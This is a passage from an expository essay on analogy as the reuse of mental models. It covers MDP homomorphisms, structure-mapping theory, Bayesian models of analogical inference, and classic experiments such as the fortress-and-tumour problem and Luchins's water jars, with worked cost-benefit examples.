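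| Construal | Minutes to build | Minutes to solve | Worth of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every button and menu on the page | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| The best small model, worked out from nothing | 12 | 1 | 10 |
| A small model adapted from the front door | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| No model (she clicks at random) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If only the time spent solving the problem counted, she should use the best small model. But that model takes 13 minutes once the time to build it is included, which is more than she has, so her best option is the model adapted from the door.

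This formula only requires a model to stay within the limit. A model that takes five minutes is as good as one that takes three if both lead to the same reward, whereas Lieder and Griffiths's formula for the best strategy would favour the quicker one. This formula also has no term for what the child already knows, although the argument is that a stock of old models lowers $C_c$. Comparing every possible $\mathcal{M}$ would take many times longer than five minutes, so the formula describes the model she should end up with, and analogy is a proposal about how she could get near it.

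### The key and the password

Nagy and colleagues describe both situations as Markov decision processes (MDPs). Their paper gives the idea in words and diagrams, so the details and rewards below are filled in for illustration. This is the door, the source of the analogy:

| State | Action | What happens | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked out, no key | Fetch the key | Locked out, with key | −1 |
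| Locked out, no key | Try a wrong key | Locked out, no key | −1 |
| Locked out, with key | Turn the key | Inside | +10 |
| Locked out, with key | Give the key to a friend | Locked out, no key | 0 |

And this is the email account, the target:

| State | Action | What happens | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged out, no password | Recall the password | Logged out, with password | −1 |
| Logged out, no password | Try a wrong password | Logged out, no password (but a fifth wrong try locks the account) | −1 |
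| Logged out, with password | Type the password | Logged in | +10 |
| Logged out, with password | Tell a friend the password | Logged out, with password | 0 |

The analogy consists of two mappings. One, $f$, matches states, so that "locked out, no key" becomes "logged out, no password". The other, $g_s$, matches the actions available in each state $s$, so that fetching the key becomes recalling the password. The pair is an MDP homomorphism, a mapping that preserves structure, if it satisfies two conditions:

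$$P_T\big(f(s') \mid f(s), g_s(a)\big) = \sum_{s'':\, f(s'') = f(s')} P_S(s'' \mid s, a)$$

$$R_T\big(f(s), g_s(a)\big) = R_S(s, a)$$

$S$ stands for the source and $T$ for the target. The sum is there because several source states may correspond to one target state. The result must be the same whether the child acts at the door and then translates the outcome, or translates first and then acts at the computer.

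The rewards match in every row, so only the transitions need checking. Fetching the key leads to "locked out, with key", which translates to "logged out, with password", the state that recalling the password leads to. Turning the key leads to "inside", which translates to "logged in", the state that typing the password leads to.

The analogy between a key and a password fails for sharing. Giving away the key leaves the child without one, so the mapping predicts that telling a friend the password will leave the child without it, but she still has it. Being locked out is worth 10 points with the key and 9 without it, so a child who trusted the analogy would wrongly expect to lose a point by sharing. She might also expect to get the password back afterwards, as she would a key, when the only remedy is to change it.

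The door and the account match for the first four wrong tries, since a wrong key leaves the door as it was and a wrong password leaves the account logged out. The fifth wrong password locks the account, and the door has no corresponding state. The email table also combines five states into the single entry "logged out, no password", one for each number of wrong tries from zero to four.

Nagy and colleagues allow for such failures by calling an analogy a *partial* homomorphism, which must satisfy the conditions only for the relevant states and actions. If the child only wants to read her email and can recall her password, the relevant rows are recalling and typing, and the match is exact.

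### When the best plan carries over

The computer scientists Balaraman Ravindran and Andrew Barto developed MDP homomorphisms to shrink large planning problems. Their main result is that if a homomorphism is exact, matching pairs of state and action have the same value under the best policy:

$$Q^{*}_S(s, a) = Q^{*}_T\big(f(s), g_s(a)\big)$$

$Q^{*}(s,a)$ is the total reward a person can expect if she takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then always acts as well as possible. Fetching the key is worth $-1 + 10 = 9$, and so is recalling the password. Any best action at the door therefore maps to a best action at the computer, so the child does not have to plan again.

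In *Approximate Homomorphisms*, Ravindran and Barto illustrate the result with a square grid that is symmetric about a diagonal. Moving east from a cell on one side of the diagonal has the same effect as moving north from its mirror image on the other side. A planner can therefore merge the two cells, solve a grid about half the size, and translate the answer back. This requires the mapping of actions to differ from state to state, because the planner could not reduce this grid if east had to map to east everywhere.

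When the match is partial, the plan that carries over is guaranteed to be the best only among the actions the mapping covers. The new situation may include a better action that has no counterpart in the old one. For example, if the child's browser has saved her password, she can log in with one click and earn 10 points, while the plan she took from the door earns 9.

### When the match is only approximate

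Ravindran and Barto also worked out how much a planner can lose by treating states and actions as equivalent when they differ slightly. The planner averages over the merged pairs, solves the averaged problem and translates the solution back. The loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(K_r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\delta_r\,\frac{K_p}{2}\right)$$

$K_r$ is the largest difference between a real reward and its average. $K_p$ is the largest total difference between the real transition probabilities and their averages, and $\delta_r$ is the range of rewards in the simplified problem. The discount factor $\gamma$, which must be less than 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later.

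Suppose that in an open grid a move east succeeds 90% of the time, a move north succeeds 80% of the time, and a failed move leaves the agent where it was. The goal is in the north-east corner, and the agent earns 1 point for every step it spends there. Averaging gives both moves a success rate of 85%, so $K_p$ is $0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1$. $K_r$ is 0 and $\delta_r$ is 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the possible loss is

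$$\frac{2}{0.1} \times \frac{0.9}{0.1} \times 0.05 = 9$$

No policy can earn more than 10 points in total, so this guarantee is nearly worthless. Yet the actual loss is zero, because the agent must make the same moves east and north whatever their success rates. Ravindran and Barto point out that a plan made with an inaccurate model can still work as long as the model ranks the actions correctly. The size of the numerical mismatch is therefore not a reliable guide to how well a plan will transfer.

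A mismatch in one place can also affect the value of actions elsewhere. Suppose the child has ten keys and doesn't know which one fits. She can try them one by one and is certain to get in. Now suppose she has ten possible passwords instead, and a fifth wrong try locks her out. The first four tries work just as they do with the keys, since she can try again after a wrong one. But even before her first try, her chance of getting in is only 50%, because she can test only five of the ten passwords.

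*Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park et al., 2025) analyses this problem for robots that exploit symmetry. A robot might learn to reach a goal, rotate what it learned by 90 degrees, and hit an obstacle that has no counterpart in the original position. The paper shows that an error of $\delta$ in a single step can grow to as much as $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in the estimated values, even for states where the symmetry holds.

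Their remedy is to use the symmetry only where it holds. The robot trains two predictors of what will happen next, one that must respect the symmetry and one that does not. Where the two disagree strongly, it drops the symmetry and learns in the ordinary way. In simulated grids and in walking and object-handling tasks, this worked better than using the symmetry everywhere. A person might likewise notice where an analogy fails by comparing it with what she sees. But she would need some knowledge of the new situation that did not come from the analogy, and the robots got theirs through the kind of experience that an analogy is supposed to reduce the need for.

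### Finding the mapping

A child who knows which old problem to use still has to match its parts to those of the new one. If each problem has ten states and every state has exactly one partner, there are $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ ways to pair them. A parent who explains three of the pairs reduces this to $7! = 5{,}040$. Nagy and colleagues suggest that remarks like "the password is like a key" help by naming the old problem and supplying part of the mapping.

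The child also has to connect the model to what she can see and do. "Unlock" means inserting and turning a piece of metal at the door, but pressing a series of keys and clicking a button at the computer. To keep the problem simple, Nagy and colleagues assume that she already knows what each click and keystroke does and lacks only a useful way of grouping them.

Ravindran and Barto showed that an artificial agent can find a mapping quickly if someone gives it a short list to choose from. In *SMDP Homomorphisms*, they describe a building with five similar rooms, each with an object to collect. The building as a whole cannot be simplified, but a partial homomorphism covers the rooms. The agent can therefore learn one way of collecting an object and leaving, then rotate or reflect it to suit each room. An agent that did this learned faster than one that learned each room separately.

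That agent knew how each room was turned. In *Relativized Options*, Ravindran and Barto had the agent work this out for itself. It started by treating eight combinations of rotation and reflection as equally probable. After each move, it raised the probability of those that had predicted the result well and lowered the others. In one room it had settled on the right combination by the tenth update, and overall it learned about as fast as an agent that had known the right combinations from the start. The agent could safely try a wrong mapping because mistakes did little harm in this building. A harder game had 40 candidate mappings because the agent also had to identify which of several robots would delay it. No room in that game matched the original exactly, but the method still performed adequately.

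In both cases the researchers supplied the simplified model of a room and the list of possible mappings. Without these, the search can be very long. Ravindran and Barto note that finding the smallest problem equivalent to a given one is NP-hard, which means that in the worst cases the computation needed by every known method grows very rapidly as the problem gets larger. This rules out the idea that people always find the ideal simplification. It does not prove that finding an analogy is equally hard, because an analogy does not have to be the smallest possible match.

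### Combining several sources

Few situations resemble a single earlier one in every part. In Nagy and colleagues' example, a child in an office understands the door from her experience at home and the conference room projector from her experience at school. They propose that people keep a library of modules, which are reusable pieces of MDPs, and combine several to model a new situation. Each module may come with part of a solution. Someone who recognises a door on a spaceship knows at once that she can open it, lock it or bang on it, and that she can't walk through it while it is closed.

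Modules that work separately may fail when combined. At home, a chair is for sitting on, but a child who sits on an identical chair on a museum pedestal will get into trouble. The chair module leaves out everything that never mattered at home, including what the chair stands on. The result of "sit" now depends on a state that belongs to another module, so a homomorphism that was exact for each module is not exact for the whole.

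Nagy and colleagues suggest that people could learn the relations between modules separately, as some artificial systems do. For example, a child might learn that pedestals change what people may do with the objects on them. She would then not have to learn this separately for chairs, vases and swords. But a scene with ten modules has 45 pairs that could interact, and checking them all brings back the frame problem that the modules were meant to avoid.

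### How modules become more abstract

A child's first "key" module may include metal, teeth and turning. A hotel key card has no teeth and doesn't turn, and a password isn't an object. Nagy and colleagues propose that people keep track of which parts of a module they regularly discard when they apply it, and gradually remove them from the module. What remains of the key is something like "one particular thing gives access", which is enough to understand a phrase such as "the key insight". Nagy and colleagues liken this to the "career of metaphor", Bowdle and Gentner's theory that a new comparison becomes a general concept through repeated use.

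An abstract module applies to more situations but contains less detail about what to do in each. The child's original module included instructions to carry her key and to look in her coat pocket if she lost it, which the abstract module leaves out. A person who kept only the abstract version would have to work out more each time, so it may be worth keeping both, even though this makes the library larger.

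Nagy and colleagues think that whole societies share the work of finding useful ways to see a problem. Idioms, stories and tools can preserve these ways of seeing. A parent who tells a child that a password is like a key is passing on a model that neither of them had to build from scratch.

### Structure mapping

*Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) proposed the best-known psychological theory of analogy, in which people match two situations by the relations within them. The rules for matching depend on the form of people's knowledge, not its subject. In the comparison of an atom to the solar system, an electron corresponds to a planet because both go round something, although they have little else in common.

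Gentner reviews the theory and the evidence for it in *Analogy* (2025). A good mapping is one-to-one, so the electron cannot match both the planet and the sun. It also has parallel connectivity, which means that if two relations correspond, the things they relate must correspond too (*Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, 2026). If "the planet orbits the sun" matches "the electron orbits the nucleus", then the sun must match the nucleus.

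People also prefer to match whole systems of relations that depend on one another, a preference Gentner calls systematicity. When they compare a password to a key, they carry over the connected idea that the key opens the lock, so a thief who has the key can get in, rather than the isolated fact that the key is next to the umbrella. Once people have aligned two systems, they fill gaps in the new one with whatever the old one has in the same position. These additions are guesses, so people have to check that each one is consistent with the mapping, doesn't contradict what they know about the new case and, if they have a goal, is relevant to it.

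An MDP homomorphism preserves what each action leads to and what reward it brings, so a detail that changes neither is irrelevant and can be left out without harming the plan. This makes it closer to a rival account by Holyoak, who defined analogy in 1985 as "similarity with respect to a goal". Homomorphisms also allow many-to-one matches. The login pages on the child's phone and laptop can both correspond to the same front door, whereas a strict one-to-one mapping would have to leave one of them out. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) explains that Holyoak and Thagard also allow such matches, by treating the constraints on a mapping as pressures to balance rather than requirements.

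But structure mapping deals with cases where the person does not know how the new situation works, which Nagy and colleagues' simplified case leaves out. If the child already knows what every click and keystroke does, she could in principle work out for herself that a thief with her password can read her messages, and the analogy would only save her computation. In most real cases, an analogy is useful partly because the person lacks this knowledge. Nagy and colleagues say that the old model could then guide exploration, but they do not work out how. Structure mapping is also better developed as a theory of what people do, since researchers have turned it into working programs and tested its predictions in many experiments.

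### Weighing several remembered structures

When the new situation is partly unknown, a person may be unsure which of her old ones it resembles. Battleday and Griffiths (2020), in *Analogy as Nonparametric Bayesian Inference over Relational Systems*, propose that people combine the predictions of all the structures they remember:

$$p(r \mid \mathcal{R}) = \sum_{M} p(r \mid \mathcal{R}, M)\; p(M \mid \mathcal{R}), \qquad p(M \mid \mathcal{R}) \propto p(\mathcal{R} \mid M)\, p(M)$$

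Here $r$ is something the person has not yet seen in the new situation, $\mathcal{R}$ is what she has seen, and each $M$ is a structure from an earlier situation. A structure gets more weight if it explains what she has seen so far and if it started with a higher weight, perhaps because she has met it often.

They tested this on 600 people, who played simple games with coloured squares. Some squares lit up when they touched, depending on their colours. Everyone played two training games, with a diagram of the rules, and then a test game without one. In the test game, squares lit up only when they touched others of their own colour. Neither, one or both of the training games had used the same rule with different colours.

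At the start of the test game, players could move two squares of one colour and a single square of another. They could see that the matching pair lit up and that squares of different colours did not. Then a partner for the single square appeared, and before anyone could touch it, the researchers asked whether the two would interact. Players had seen nothing in the game that answered this, so they had to rely on earlier experience. Those who had encountered the structure once before scored higher than those who had never encountered it, and those who had encountered it twice scored higher still.

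We can approximate the model's prediction by ignoring structures that contradict what players have seen. Two structures remain, one in which the new pair lights up and one in which it doesn't. Battleday and Griffiths gave each a starting weight of 0.5 and added 1 for each training game that matched it. The predicted probability that the pair lights up is then 0.5 for players with no matching game, $1.5/2 = 0.75$ with one and $2.5/3 = 0.83$ with two. People's answers were close to the model's predictions for zero and two matching games but lower than predicted for one.

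People also gave some probability to squares of different colours interacting, which the model ruled out. Battleday and Griffiths improved the fit by adding a flexible learner that considers every possible structure. To have enough effect, the learner needed a starting weight of about 600, compared with roughly 1 for each remembered game. They take this as a sign that the learner was too flexible and that people were considering a smaller set of alternatives.

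The experiment shows that people apply a pattern of relations to new materials, and do so more readily when they have met the pattern more often. It is less clear that they did so by mapping one game onto another. A player could have learned the abstract rule "squares light up with their own colour" and applied it to new colours without matching old squares to new ones.

In this model, a person relies less on analogy as she learns how a particular situation works, but more on it over her lifetime. Suppose a remembered structure starts with a probability of 0.9 and a new theory with 0.1, and each observation has a probability of 0.5 under the remembered structure and 0.9 under the new theory. Each observation multiplies the odds in favour of the new theory by 1.8, so the new theory becomes the more probable of the two after four observations. Over a lifetime, a person collects more structures,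 so a new situation is more likely to fit one of them and she needs a new theory less often. Battleday and Griffiths suggest that this is why older people tend to interpret things in familiar terms while younger people learn from scratch.

The experiment does not test either change closely. By the second round of the test game, players had seen every combination of colours, and all three groups were equally sure of the answer. The model predicts this, but so does any theory in which people believe what they have just seen.

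The model also does not account for the computation it requires. It compares the new situation with every remembered one, and for each it tries every way of assigning the new objects to the old roles. This is manageable with two training games and a handful of squares, but with a lifetime of experience it would take far more computation than the on-demand objective allows.

### What the proposal leaves open

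Nagy and colleagues call their account a sketch. They report no experiments or simulations and have not fitted a model to behaviour. The abstract of a later version, *Analogy as reuse in mental model construction*, still describes a framework that "points toward a process-level account". The studies of mazes, melodies and patterns that make the idea plausible tested models in which people reuse pieces of solutions without mapping one problem onto another.

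The definition of a partial homomorphism also excludes very little until someone specifies what is relevant. Almost any two problems match if few enough of their transitions are compared. A vending machine is like a front door if all that matters is putting something into a slot. Ravindran and Barto similarly observe that approximate homomorphisms exist between any two MDPs, though most are useless. Goodman's complaint about similarity applies here too. Requiring a close match does not solve the problem, because it would rule out distant analogies such as "the key insight". *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) notes that approximate homomorphisms allow only small variations around strict equality. A person would have to judge which transitions matter before solving the new problem, but the analogy was supposed to provide that judgement.

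Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained how people extract modules, combine them or decide that no old model will work. They also do not explain how a person finds the right source when nobody names it. If the child had 1,000 modules with ten states each, and no parent to help, she would have about 3.6 billion combinations of module and mapping to consider. Nagy and colleagues suggest that she could learn from experience which ones to try first, but they do not say what in the login page would remind her of a door.

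## When people find and use a helpful analogy

Without a parent's hint, the child at the login page would have to search her memory to find the front-door analogy, and the search would take time whether or not it succeeded. She could instead work out how the page works without an analogy.

### When searching memory is worthwhile

Let $S$ be the cost of solving the problem afresh, $R$ the cost of searching memory for a similar one, and $M$ the cost of matching the old problem to the new one and adapting its solution. Novick and Holyoak (1991) treat adapting as a separate step, because a person who has found and matched an old problem may still have to change its solution. If the search finds a usable match with probability $p$, and the person otherwise solves the problem afresh, her average cost is $R + pM + (1-p)S$. This is less than $S$ when

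$$R < p\,(S - M)$$

Suppose that someone needs 10 minutes to solve a problem afresh, 2 minutes to search for an analogy and 3 minutes to adapt one if she finds it. She should search only if $p$, the chance of finding a helpful analogy, is greater than 2/7, or about 29%. If solving the problem afresh takes 30 minutes, $p$ only has to be greater than 2/27, or about 7%. People who use their time well should therefore look for analogies mostly when a problem is hard.

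A search can also turn up a bad match. If she fails to notice, she adapts it, gets a wrong answer and loses $L$ as a result. When this happens with probability $b$, the condition becomes

$$R < p\,(S - M) - b\,(M + L - S)$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.4 and a wrong answer is as bad as losing 20 minutes. Searching saves 0.8 minutes on average if there are no bad matches. If there are, it is worthwhile only when $b$ is below about 6%. If she always notices that a match is bad after adapting it, she loses only the 3 minutes she spent adapting it, and searching is worthwhile as long as $b$ is below about 27%.

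She can't know $p$ or $b$ before she searches, so she would have to estimate them from experience, perhaps using features of the problem, as people seem to do when they choose between strategies.

### The fortress and the tumour

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) measured how often people find and use an analogy, using a problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up only where they meet.

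Before working on this problem, some participants read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road will explode under a large force but not under a small group. The general splits his army into small groups and sends each down a different road, so that they all arrive together.

| Experiment | No story | Story but no hint | Story and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second (143 people) | 8% | not tested | 76% |
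| Fourth (27 people; the story was one of three) | not tested | 20% | 92% |
| Fifth (17 of the 47 people, who read only this story, before the problem) | not tested | 41% | 76% in total |

The hint was only that an earlier story might help, with no explanation of how. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, report that across these experiments and a 1983 series by Gick and Holyoak, roughly 10% of people found the solution without a story, 30% with a story, and 75% with a story and a hint. Since 10% would have found the solution anyway, only about 20% found and applied the analogy without a hint. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the comparison and also found that the hint helped.

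Forgetting does not explain the gap. In the fourth experiment, people in both groups had just written the story out from memory, and the group without a hint recalled about 34 of its 43 statements, compared with 32 in the group with a hint. Three people solved the problem without a hint, but two of them gave only partial solutions and said they had not thought of using the stories.

### Why the gap is a problem for the theory

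Nagy and colleagues propose that analogies to solved problems save people much of the work of modelling new ones. In the fourth experiment, most people had a suitable source in memory but did not use it. Looking through three stories would have taken little time, and the results with a hint suggest that it would have raised their chance of finding a solution from 20% to 92%. That increase would have been worth about 7 points to someone who valued a solution at 10 points.

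One reply is that the participants had no reason to expect this. They had learned the stories for a supposed memory test, and the last three stories a person has read seldom contain the answer to a medical problem. If $p$ is 0.05, then with the figures above, a search takes two minutes but saves only 0.35 minutes on average, so not searching is the right choice. The hint raises $p$, and it also lowers $R$ by telling people where to look. Gick and Holyoak note that testing every memory in turn would be impractical in everyday life.

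A theorist can make this reply fit almost any result by choosing $p$ afterwards. To get a prediction, an experimenter could set up two long series of problems, one in which an earlier story helps half the time and another in which it helps one time in twenty. People who weigh the effort of searching should learn to search in the first series and to stop searching in the second.

The results of one group in the fifth experiment are harder to explain by the effort of searching. These 20 people worked on the tumour problem for 10 minutes, stopped to read and memorise the fortress story, and then went back to the problem. The story was fresh in their minds, so $R$ was close to zero. Yet only 35% solved the problem before the hint, and another 30% after it. Gick and Holyoak suggest that people trying to remember exact wording may store a story in too much detail to see what it shares with another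 problem. If so, a search can succeed only after people have described the old problem in general enough terms, and the simple formula leaves out the effort this takes.

The fortress story is also limited as evidence about reuse because Nagy and colleagues' theory is mostly about a person's own earlier solutions, and these transferred less well. In the third experiment, participants had to work out for themselves what the general should do. Of the 22 who thought of splitting up the army, 41% solved the tumour problem, even though the researchers had told them that the first problem might help. People usually had about three ideas for the general, so the useful one was mixed in with others.

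The evidence is also weaker for problems that people solve in a series of steps, the kind that Markov decision processes describe. Gick and Holyoak cite a study by Reed and colleagues in which solving one river-crossing puzzle did not help people solve another with a similar structure unless the experimenters explained which parts corresponded. However, Hayes and Simon found transfer between versions of the Tower of Hanoi, another step-by-step puzzle.

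### What reminds people of an old problem

Holyoak and Koh varied how similar the story was to the tumour problem. In their story, the filament of an expensive light bulb has broken, and a laboratory repairs it by aiming several weak lasers at it from different directions, because one strong laser would break the glass. Some versions replace the lasers with ultrasound, which is less like X-rays. This changes the surface of the story but not its logic. In other versions, the laboratory uses several beams because no single machine is strong enough. This changes the structure, because the story no longer involves something fragile that a strong beam would destroy, as the tumour problem does. About 16 people read each version.

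| Version of the story | Solved the tumour problem before a hint | Solved it in total |
|---|---|---|
| Laser, fragile glass | 69% | 75% |
| Ultrasound, fragile glass | 38% | 81% |
| Laser, weak machines | 33% | 60% |
| Ultrasound, weak machines | 13% | 47% |

Before the hint, changing the surface and changing the structure hurt performance about equally. After the hint, people did about as well with ultrasound as with lasers, but still did worse when the structure differed. Shared structure therefore helped people find the story as well as use it. Researchers often conclude that surface likeness determines which old problem people find and that shared structure determines whether they can use it. The table fits the second claim, but the first is too simple because it leaves out the role of structure.

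We can estimate $p$, how often people found the story, by dividing the first column by the second. Among those able to use the fragile-glass story, about 92% found it unaided in the laser version, compared with 47% in the ultrasound version, so changing the instrument roughly halved $p$.

Holyoak and Koh explain this by proposing that each feature of the new problem slightly activates every memory that shares it. These activations add up, and a memory comes to mind once its total is high enough. This also explains why people sometimes find analogies easily. In another of their experiments, 21 students had read about the tumour problem in a textbook three to seven days earlier. Without any hint, 81% solved the light bulb problem, compared with 10% of students who had used other textbooks.

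Relying on surface features may be a better use of limited computation than searching by structure, even if it fails more often. Suppose a search by surface features takes half a minute and finds a usable match 30% of the time. With the earlier values for $S$ and $M$, it saves $0.3 \times 7 - 0.5 = 1.6$ minutes on average. If a search by structure succeeds half the time but takes 4 minutes, because the person first has to work out the structure of the new problem, she loses half a minute on average.

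This argument depends on how often problems that look alike also have similar solutions. Gentner says that surface and relational similarity often occur together in ordinary life. If someone measured how often, as researchers did with words in newspaper headlines, the account could predict how much people should rely on each cue. For now, it mostly explains a result psychologists had already found.

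Some psychologists doubt that surface features dominate retrieval outside the laboratory. Raynal, Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the "retrieval gap"*, had students read short anecdotes about familiar kinds of event, such as pretending to like a gift, and report any memories that came to mind. When the details were typical, such as an unwanted sweater, 319 of the 502 memories matched the anecdote in both the kind of event and the type of detail. The researchers then gave other students anecdotes with unusual details, such as an unwanted pen, to separate the two cues. Of the 311 memories these students reported, 211 matched only the kind of event and 16 only the type of detail.

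Raynal, Clément and Sander (2024) showed people video clips in an earlier study, *The role of surface and structural similarities*. In one, a guest at a birthday party finds a hair on her piece of cake and gives that piece to someone else so that she can take the last clean one. Such clips reminded people more often of an earlier clip with the same plot than of one with the same setting.

Raynal and colleagues conclude that people search by structure when they have a familiar category for it and by surface when they don't. Few people have a category for "small forces that converge on a target". But some of the unusual details in the 2026 study, such as carrying seaweed on boat trips, may have matched few memories, which would make surface cues look weak. The students also did not have to use what they remembered to solve anything. In a study that Gentner describes, Trench and Minervino asked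 people to argue for something by comparing it to a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% used the film when the situation resembled it on the surface, and 30% did when it did not.

A resource-rational account can accommodate both sets of results, since a familiar category makes an event's structure quick to recognise and so reduces the effort of searching by structure. The 2026 study also provides some of the evidence about the environment that the account requires. Another 90 people confirmed that they had encountered the typical versions of the events more often. When students saw only a label, such as "pretending to like a gift", they recalled the typical versions far more often than the unusual ones. We would expect this if people most easily recall what they are most likely to need, but it would also happen if they simply had more memories of typical events.

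### Matching structures with limited computation

Gentner and Forbus (2025) explain that matching the parts of two problems is a case of graph matching, which is NP-complete, so the computation generally grows exponentially with the size of the descriptions. Their program, the structure-mapping engine, avoids most of this computation by accepting a match that may not be the best.

They illustrate it with an analogy between water and heat. Water flows through a pipe from a beaker to a vial because the pressure in the beaker is higher. Heat flows along a metal bar from hot coffee to an ice cube. The program works in three stages:

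1. It pairs every relation in one description with every identical or nearly identical relation in the other, without checking that the pairs are consistent. The beaker has both a greater pressure and a greater diameter than the vial, so the program pairs each of these facts with the coffee's greater temperature.
2. It groups the pairs into small clusters in which each thing has only one partner. It gives each cluster a score, which is higher for larger and more deeply connected systems of relations. The cluster with pressure scores highest.
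3. It starts with the highest-scoring cluster and adds others as long as they are consistent with it. It then fills gaps in the heat description from the water description, and infers that the difference in temperature causes the heat to flow.

The third stage is "greedy" because the program never checks whether a different starting cluster would have led to a better overall result. The computation grows in proportion to $n^2 \log n$, where $n$ is the size of the descriptions. Going from 10 items to 20 multiplies the computation by about 5, while the number of ways to pair every item with a partner rises from about 3.6 million to more than two quintillion.

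There is some evidence that people also begin by lining up the two sides of an analogy. Wolff and Gentner showed people metaphors such as "some salesmen are bulldozers", forwards and reversed. When people had to respond within half a second, they judged both versions equally comprehensible, though they rejected scrambled sentences. By 1.6 seconds they strongly preferred the forward version. If people began by taking an idea from "bulldozers" and applying it to "salesmen", the direction should have mattered from the start.

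The engine's first stage is fast because it considers only relations that are already nearly the same in both descriptions. The general captures a fortress and the doctor destroys a tumour, so the relations match only if both are described as overcoming something. The engine leaves this step to the person or program that writes the descriptions. People wrote most of them by hand in early research, but other programs have produced most of them in the last two decades. The shortcut makes matching manageable but moves part of the difficulty into describing the problems, where people in the fortress experiments also seem to have failed.

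Even a fast matcher would be too slow to run on everything in memory. A related model, MAC/FAC ("many are called but few are chosen"), first uses a crude measure, which mostly ignores how the parts of a problem connect, to compare the new problem with every stored one. It then passes only the few best candidates to the structure-mapping engine. Suppose a person has 1,000 solved problems in memory, a full match takes one second and a crude comparison takes a thousandth of a second. Fully matching every problem would take almost 17 minutes, while making 1,000 crude comparisons and then fully matching the best three would take 4 seconds.

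Reducing computation in this way makes distant analogies harder to retrieve. The fortress story shares few details with the tumour problem, so it may never reach the second stage, even though it would be the best match there. Gentner and Forbus report that MAC/FAC reproduces people's tendency to retrieve surface matches. This shows that a first stage requiring little computation is enough to produce the tendency, but the model's designers knew about the tendency when they built it, so the result is another case of accommodation.

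### Comparing examples and becoming an expert

People find distant analogies more often after comparing two examples. In Gick and Holyoak's 1983 experiments, some people read two stories about converging forces, such as the fortress story and one about putting out a large fire from several sides, and wrote down how they were alike. Both before and after the hint, these people were more likely to solve the tumour problem than people who had read one such story and an unrelated one. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparing examples the best-established way to promote this kind of transfer.

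The pressure to compress could explain why two examples should help more than one. Suppose each story takes 100 bits to store, of which 40 describe the general plan. A person could store the plan separately and use a 5-bit reference to it in each story. This takes 105 bits instead of 100 for one story, but 170 instead of 200 for two. A learner who is short of memory should therefore extract the plan after the second story. This comes closer to a prediction than the argument about surface cues, because it follows from the theory without any assumption about how often an analogy will be useful.

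The compression argument doesn't explain why people need to compare the stories deliberately. Finding the shared plan takes effort, as finding the opposites rule did in the allergist task. Someone who reads the stories separately may also never have both in mind at once.

After comparing the stories, people may no longer be using an analogy to either of them. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) suggest that several examples can lead people to form a general rule, which people can apply more successfully than the examples themselves. They add that the rule might also help people find and apply the examples. Holyoak and Koh point out that solving a new problem with the rule alone is not clear evidence of transfer from a particular earlier case. Comparison, the best-established way to improve transfer, may work partly by making analogy to a solved problem unnecessary.

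Experts also find structural matches more easily in their own field, according to studies that Gentner reviews. For example, melting ice raises the temperature, which melts more ice, and a microphone picks up sound from its own speaker, which makes the sound louder. Both are positive feedback loops, but in a 2024 study, Raynal and colleagues cite an experiment in which a description of the ice reminded people of an unrelated environmental topic more often than of the microphone. Someone who has learned to think of the ice as a feedback loop has a cue for recalling the microphone. Gentner suggests that technical terms help experts form such categories.

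In the formula, expertise reduces the time a search by structure takes. If the 4-minute search in the earlier example takes an expert half a minute, it saves her 3 minutes on average and is better than the search by surface features. The account therefore predicts that people switch from surface features to structure as they learn, and that they switch earlier in fields where problems that look alike often need different solutions. The first prediction fits earlier findings. Testing the second would mean comparing fields, or training people on sets of problems that differ in how misleading appearances are.

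### When an old method gets in the way

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people measured out amounts of water with three jars. In one problem the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the goal is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice:

$$127 - 21 - 2 \times 3 = 100$$

After solving several problems with the same method, people had to measure 20 units using jars that held 23, 49 and 3 units. The practised method works, since $49 - 23 - 2 \times 3 = 20$, but $23 - 3 = 20$ is much easier. Most people who had practised the long method used it again, while people without the practice usually found the short one.

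In this task people easily found an old problem whose solution carried over correctly to the new one. But the new problem, like a login page with a saved password, also offered a better action with no counterpart in the old problems.

Continuing with the long method may still have been reasonable. Suppose the long method takes 12 seconds, the short method takes 4, and looking for a short method takes 3. Looking is worthwhile if the chance of finding one is greater than 3/8. Someone who began with no idea how common shortcuts were, then met five problems without any, could reasonably put the chance at 1/7, so she should not look. The same reasoning predicts that people should look more often if the practised method takes longer, or if a few of the practice problems contain shortcuts.

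The resource-rational account fits another of Luchins's problems less well. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a goal of 25, the long method gives 42, but $28 - 3 = 25$ still works. Many people who had practised the long method failed to solve this problem. Continuing with a method that has clearly failed saves no effort, so a person who weighs effort against results should start looking for another. She might first check her arithmetic, but that would explain only a delay, not a failure to solve the problem.

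Analogies can narrow people's thinking in a similar way. In Gick and Holyoak's second experiment, 28% of the people who had read no story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 2% of those who had read the fortress story. The fortress group also offered about half as many other ideas overall. Stopping early was sensible here because the story led to a good solution.

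In the third experiment, some participants' plan for the general led them to a bad plan for treating the tumour. Of the 24 people who suggested sending small groups down a single road one after another, 42% went on to suggest spreading the rays out over time, compared with 14% of the others. This doesn't work, because the rays still affect the healthy tissue as much as the tumour. It could be an example of a bad match that goes unnoticed, the case in which searching memory does the most harm. However, the researchers had asked people to write down every idea, including those they rejected, so some may have seen the flaw.

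## How AI systems allocate computation and reuse solved problems

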